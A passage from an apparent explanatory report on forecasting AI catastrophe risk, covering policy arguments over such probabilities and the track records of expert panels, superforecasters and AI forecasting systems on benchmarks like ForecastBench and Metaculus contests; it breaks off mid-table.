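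A forecast can also change the risk. Suppose the 3% forecast is correct if nothing changes, but governments hear the warning and adopt safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the danger. The actual risk falls to 0.3%, as the other forecaster predicted. Even thousands of years of data would then support the lower forecast, although the higher one was right about the risk without safeguards and may have made the world safer.

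Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating which policies they assume, as those in the Delphi study of 24 risks did. But if governments adopt new safeguards, the forecasts that assumed none can't be tested against what happens.

Estimating the risk without any safeguards is also harder for AI than for natural hazards. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. If we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Forecasters can leave human action out of an estimate of asteroid risk, but they can't do the same for AI, which wouldn't exist without human action. Companies also make their systems more controllable in order to sell them, so there is no clear line between ordinary product development and protection against catastrophe. Forecasters can still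 compare the risk under two specific policies, as the biosecurity experts did for an epidemic with and without safeguards, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low forecasts have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report calculates a tiny probability, the calculation assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

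$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \lnot A)\,P(\lnot A) .$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the reader's total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the report's calculation would barely change that total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. A reader with the same doubts about that argument would still put the total risk at about one in a million.

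A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

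This correction makes little difference to most forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it can greatly raise the lowest ones, such as the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% for 2070. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this figure is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is about 0.01%, or 500 times his figure. Thorstad may already have allowed for this, since his figure could be an overall judgment rather than a calculation. The correction can also lower a forecast. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but they see a 20% chance that the argument fails and would otherwise say 3%, their forecast should be about 80%.

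Nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if a given argument fails, and a model can't be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong. The formula requires both numbers, so it is better for showing that a tiny estimate is unjustified than for producing a better one. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help more, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support.

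### The case against using the numbers in policy

Because of these difficulties, Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should not be based on probabilities of AI-caused extinction. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail in this case.

Insurers predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

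A good theory helps astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

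The rest of the estimate is the forecaster's opinion, and opinions differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. A good record on elections would not make us believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens will land next year, and it doesn't settle who is right about extinction either.

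The essay adds that a forecaster's record might not even reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. Its example compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

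These numbers are less alarming than they look. The two imagined forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a true probability below 1%, so chance results on the other 99 hide the difference between the forecasters. Checking the low forecasts directly would be much quicker. By the rule of three, if someone gives 1% to 300 independent events and none of them happens, 1% was probably too high. Such a check can detect exaggeration of small risks in general, but doing so for AI extinction is still very hard because there are not 300 similar events to check.

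Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess is not such a reason. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would burden companies and researchers because of a danger that the government cannot demonstrate. They prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

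Other critics object to how people use the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. Recht similarly criticizes the "illusory objectivity" of AI forecasts and compares them to the computer models of overpopulation in the 1970s. There is some evidence that the figures mean little to the people who hear them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

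Harford asks what the forecasts are for. People often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, and an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story in which planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their total may well have been right, but they had not considered that laptops and game consoles would supply it. Similarly, a government could not use a correct forecast of 6% to decide whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about AI systems that escape control.

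### What a rough range can decide

The main reply is that governments cannot avoid relying on a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Whenever doing nothing is an option, people have to work with rough and contested estimates.

A short calculation shows what a refusal to act implies. A measure that costs *C* and removes a share *s* of a risk *p* of losing *L* is worthwhile if

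$$p > \frac{C}{s \times L} .$$

At AIRO's rate of $2.2 million per death, 800 million deaths correspond to a loss of $1,760 trillion. The two measures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above | At 0.3% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and emergency plans | $10 billion | 10% | 0.006% | Yes | Yes |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | 50% | 0.57% | No | Yes |

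A government that rejects the cheap measure because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 17,000, even if it never states a probability. The two forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of ten, but both should support the testing. They disagree about the pause, and five years without a catastrophe would not bring them closer to agreement. A rough range can therefore be enough to decide on cheap precautions but not on very expensive ones, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

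The share of risk that the pause would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile at any value of *p*. In a comment on their essay, Englander replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a sensible policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. This objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor demand strong evidence for high estimates because supporters of those estimates want to limit people's freedom, but letting companies release powerful systems without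 testing also exposes people to a risk they did not choose.

Multiplying losses by their probabilities can also justify almost anything, because a large enough loss would outweigh every ordinary concern even if its chance were one in a trillion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of most estimates, but the critics reject those numbers. Ord and colleagues have a better answer for actions with no plausible way of causing harm. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't help with AI, because there are plausible ways for AI to cause a disaster and people disagree about how likely they are.

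The critics are right that nobody has shown skill at forecasting this kind of event, so a government should not decide whether to take a drastic step based on the difference between the panel's 2% and AIRO's 6%. Their political argument also still holds after the calculation, because a government can spend its own research budget on a contested risk much more easily than it can justify a ban. But their objections apply to low estimates as much as to high ones, and do not justify treating the risk as zero.

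*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do. They plan for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This would answer much of Harford's complaint, because a scenario describes what might go wrong and what the response would be. But planners with a limited budget still have to leave some scenarios out, and they can hardly do that without some idea of which are more likely.

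## How accurate experts and superforecasters have been about AI

Researchers can't score forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes, but they can score panels' forecasts of AI progress, because many questions about benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical breakthroughs have resolved. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. This is a reason to distrust their expectations about progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their estimates of risk are too low.

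### The 2022 tournament after three years

The first accuracy results from the 2022 tournament came in September 2025, with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then 38 of 172 questions had resolved. (The tournament had 59 questions by another count, so the institute probably counts each deadline separately here.) They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four results on AI, to which the two groups had given these probabilities:

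| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts, but both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters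 in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a participant at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

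Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The crowd's median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's success does not make it useful for forecasting catastrophic risk, because it gives an AI catastrophe a probability of zero every year and would be right every year until one happened.

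The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters hold different views on long-term risk, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks for 2100 were all close to zero. This was a weak test for AI, because a participant who understood AI well could still score badly on questions about hydrogen prices. Luck also has a large effect on scores from so few questions, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15.

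### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Todd compared a more recent set of forecasts with the state of AI in October 2026. He had joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panelists predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average. AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

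LEAP's panelists were too cautious again in the spring of 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year. The time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

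Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, the same rate of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances the leaders promised in six months generally took six to 18. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges bold public predictions more harshly. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. The four misses included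 predictions about 2025 by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The two assessments are compatible, because the site counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was.

The timing of Todd's comparison makes underestimates look more common than they are. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. A forecast that is too low can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He suspects this is too high, but nobody can be sure until the year is over. The final results will probably be more balanced, though the timing doesn't explain the result on FrontierMath, where AI came close to his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

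A group that expected rapid progress did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through the newsletter and social media of the website AI Digest. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

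| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
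| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on most benchmarks but too optimistic on one. They did worse on AI's real-world effects, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of about three.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median forecasts were 65% for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many had doubted that models would soon give novices meaningful help with such weapons, so even a group unusually worried about AI underestimated one of the dangers it was worried about. But the ratings describe what OpenAI thinks its models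 can do, so forecasting them is still quite different from forecasting actual harm.

### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

The forecasters' most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, "top human and AI superforecasters" gave AI only a 5% chance of solving another that year. He doesn't name the forecasters, say how many there were, or quote the question they answered.

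Within months, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had shown that the equations can "blow up", and the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The work took 88 hours and cost at least $10 million in computing and electricity, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

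Some critics objected that the proof relies on a specially designed outside force, which they consider a loophole in the problem as Clay wrote it. 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge published a proof of a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had written with the AI model Claude. The team that maintains Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. OpenAI had also proved half of a third problem, on the Yang-Mills theory of particle physics, in October.

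Other groups had been forecasting the same breakthrough for years. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) gives the median expert's forecast for 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median forecasts for 2030 from the panel and from Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP. Metaculus users also made forecasts for the site's question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024).

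| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median year about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| 17 Metaculus users | Median date December 2035 |

Some of these forecasts won't count as wrong. Metaculus requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP also counts substantial help from AI, but only if Clay recognizes the solution. Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028.

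Mayland found the two-year rule and therefore put his forecast for 2027 near zero. He will almost certainly be right, with a Brier score of 0.0004, although AI solved the problem more than a year before that deadline. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but if it was his answer to LEAP's question, it will score well too. It is less certain how the forecasts for 2030 will score. Clay took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay now would mean that forecasters who correctly expected AI to solve the problem by 2030 were scored as wrong.

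The wording matters just as much for the 5% forecast. Its Brier score is 0.90 if the question was whether AI would produce a correct solution in 2026, but 0.0025 if the question required official recognition that year. Alexander treats the forecast as a miss, so he presumably means the first version, but a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

The forecasters' reasons are more informative than the score. Mayland noted that the problems were on average about a century old and that only one had been solved, but this base rate is a poor guide once a new kind of problem solver arrives. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median, mainly because he gave weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said at the beginning of 2025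 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. A competitor solved one after about 20 months, which fits Todd's rule for company leaders well.

### Forecasts over decades

Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 look much further ahead than any of these. The best direct evidence on long-range forecasting comes from world politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as forecasts looked further ahead. Some long-range forecasting is therefore possible, at least for things that have changed slowly for decades, but AI is changing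 quickly and is unfamiliar.

Early long-range predictions about AI were often too optimistic. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, so any of these made in 1960 had proved wrong by 1985. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

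There is some reason to expect later surveys to be more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But it argues that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that AI experts could use similar trends. Six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, ranging from writing school essays to folding laundry, and judged that the researchers had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

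Later surveys have been less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two consecutive surveys, to 2047. The median for full automation of work moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasters who had already accounted for the available evidence would need to move their dates by decades only after very surprising news. Differences in wording can also shift the dates by 10 to 15 years, so 2047 is not a precise forecast.

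### Do the misses lean one way?

The tournament's four AI results may amount to fewer than four separate surprises, because they all depended heavily on how fast language models would improve. A forecaster who was wrong about that would probably be wrong about all four.

If the four results were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', so the outcome would favor the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If instead the least likely result, the olympiad gold, guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the outcome would favor the experts' view by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

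Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress even after learning of the error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organized in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated both, and forecasts were again too low in a second contest, on progress by 2023. The tournament's participants made the same mistake in 2022, and LEAP's panelists made it in 2025 and 2026. Misses in a single survey may share one cause, but by 2026 forecasters had had several chances to correct the error, so the later misses are better evidence of a lasting bias than four misses in one survey would be.

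The record doesn't consistently favor either AI experts or forecasters. In Steinhardt's contests, the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, which is the reverse of what happened in the tournament. Forecasters don't always underestimate progress either. As a group, the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis got most benchmarks about right. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Alexander adds that some experts don't think forecasts of AI progress have a special problem.

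Since 2021, most panels have underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Their record in forecasting AI's effects on the world is mixed. Todd and most other forecasters were right, for example, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### From faster progress to higher risk

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress probably give lower forecasts of catastrophe than they otherwise would, because they expect faster progress to be more dangerous. Judging by the LEAP panel's conditional forecasts, the experts' median forecast for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5% if they became certain of rapid progress and changed nothing else. This substantial increase is the largest that correcting for underestimated progress can produce, unless AI advances even faster than the rapid scenario describes.

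The correction is similarly limited for the tournament's superforecasters. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction reached only 1% even when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Their estimates were low mostly because they doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone, and the olympiad result does not address that doubt.

Justifying an estimate above 5% would require arguing that the conditional forecast is also too low. One argument is that people who failed to imagine what AI could do in mathematics may also fail to imagine what it could do in a conflict or a laboratory. This is plausible, and the forecasts of OpenAI's weapons rating give it some support, but the evidence from the biosecurity studies described earlier is mixed. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a written test, but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

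More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either answer would again test forecasts of the pace of progress, and the two groups could still disagree about how dangerous AGI is.

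## How accurate AI forecasters have been

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and contests on Metaculus. An AI catastrophe is much less likely and more distant than most events in these tests, and AI forecasters have almost no record on such events.

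### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

ForecastBench uses only questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 questions every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two kinds. A program generates 250 dataset questions from public statistics, for example, whether long-run inflation expectations will be higher in a year. The other 250 are market questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each kind counts for half of the overall score.

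Forecasters often answer different questions, so their plain Brier scores aren't comparable. Someone who answers only questions that are nearly settled will score well without much skill. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{difficulty} .$$

A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day of the forecasting deadline. If one forecaster averages 0.05 on questions where the price averaged 0.04, and another averages 0.15 on questions where the price averaged 0.17, subtracting the difficulty gives them adjusted scores of 0.01 and −0.02. The second forecaster therefore ranks higher despite having a worse unadjusted score.

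Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's skill together, much as a chess rating system can rank players who have never played each other. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer AI models have answered none of them. Comparing the two groups therefore depends on older models that share questions with each, and the comparison becomes less reliable as more models are needed to link them.

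### From a clear human lead to near parity

In 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's. Karger and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were about as accurate as the median forecast of ordinary people.

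By October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to Bastani and colleagues. The public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found a similar ranking on 464 Metaculus questions, with leading models ahead of the site's crowd but well behind a group of experts.

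Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, with systems from xAI and the forecasting company Cassi tied for second place. In March the institute switched to the scale from 0 to 100 mentioned earlier, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

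$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100 .$$

The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the two AI systems 67.9. The new scale didn't change the rankings, but it moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, so that date is only a rough estimate.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

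### What "indistinguishable" means

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about four times in ten. For Google DeepMind's entry, the figure is about one in seven. Researchers usually conclude that a difference is real only if this probability, called the p-value, is below 0.05, and both values are well above that.

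A test can fail to find a difference that exists. With only ten questions, even a mediocre forecaster would usually be indistinguishable from a superforecaster. The market comparison uses more questions, but Dominus (2026) counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data. Their average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system was 0.0220 better than the market on its own set of questions, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403.

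The difference between the two, 0.0047, is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so Cassi's higher rank is not evidence that its system is more accurate. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest here, but its objections are specific, and the institute had already acknowledged some of them.

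According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters who last took part in 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports an average of about eight forecasters per question, half the company's minimum for a basic project.

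The difficulty adjustment corrects fairly well for differences in the questions forecasters answered. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an easier or harder mix of market questions and found an effect of only 0.0006. But no adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do today, working in teams and with AI tools. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 and had apparently not published any results by early December.

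Good Judgment also points out that AI developers get many attempts. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who said in a LEAP survey that some system will eventually pass the human score by chance. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters.

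By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on that table, which is harder to attribute to luck. But these successes are not independent, because the same surprises can help every entry that answers the same questions. Cassi's result on market questions could still be a lucky pick from 527 entries. Dominus argues that it is not, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system before his analysis, but the institute chose it for ranking high on many of the same questions. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

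Another objection is that half of the questions come from statistical series, where a machine can quickly look up the history and calculate a base rate. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The institute replies that it scores the two kinds of question separately and that an AI system now leads on market questions too.

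A more basic reply is that looking things up is part of forecasting. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to think AI lacked the necessary judgment, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he suspects that people often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take them too long. One AI system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer a single question. Such thorough research is an advantage on many subjects, but it helps less with an AI catastrophe, because there are no past results to look up.

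### How much forecasters add to the market price

The best-supported objection is that AI forecasters can copy market prices. Forecasters on the main ForecastBench leaderboard can see each market's price as it stood ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

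Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by always submitting the displayed price, and compared this with the scores in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

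Simple models that were not given the market price were barely more accurate than answering 50% every time. When they were given the price, they were still less accurate than the price itself. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

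The index also depends on when the institute publishes it. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Before converting scores to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, and the newer questions were harder.

The comparison between people and AI is still fair in one respect, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But a high score on these questions mainly means that a forecaster can improve slightly on a good estimate. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and reconsiders if they are far apart, a check that isn't available for forecasts of an AI catastrophe. According to Bastani and colleagues, this check improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01, so without it the gap of 0.017 to the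 superforecasters would have been about 0.027.

The Financial Times looked at forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, a case where market prices could be wrong. According to Good Judgment's description of the test, an AI system forecast the decisions about as well as the market did, and its written reasons cited market prices. Before the bank cut rates in September 2025, the market probability of a cut was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast was below 90% for a time, while superforecasters stayed at 100%. The superforecasters were right to be more confident, but everyone expected the cut, so this one decision is weak evidence of who has better judgment.

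### Live contests with people

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. According to Wilson's *FutureEval spring results* (2026), the Pros have three days for each question and can read and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on those questions does not count towards the comparison.

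On each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. If the Pros gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
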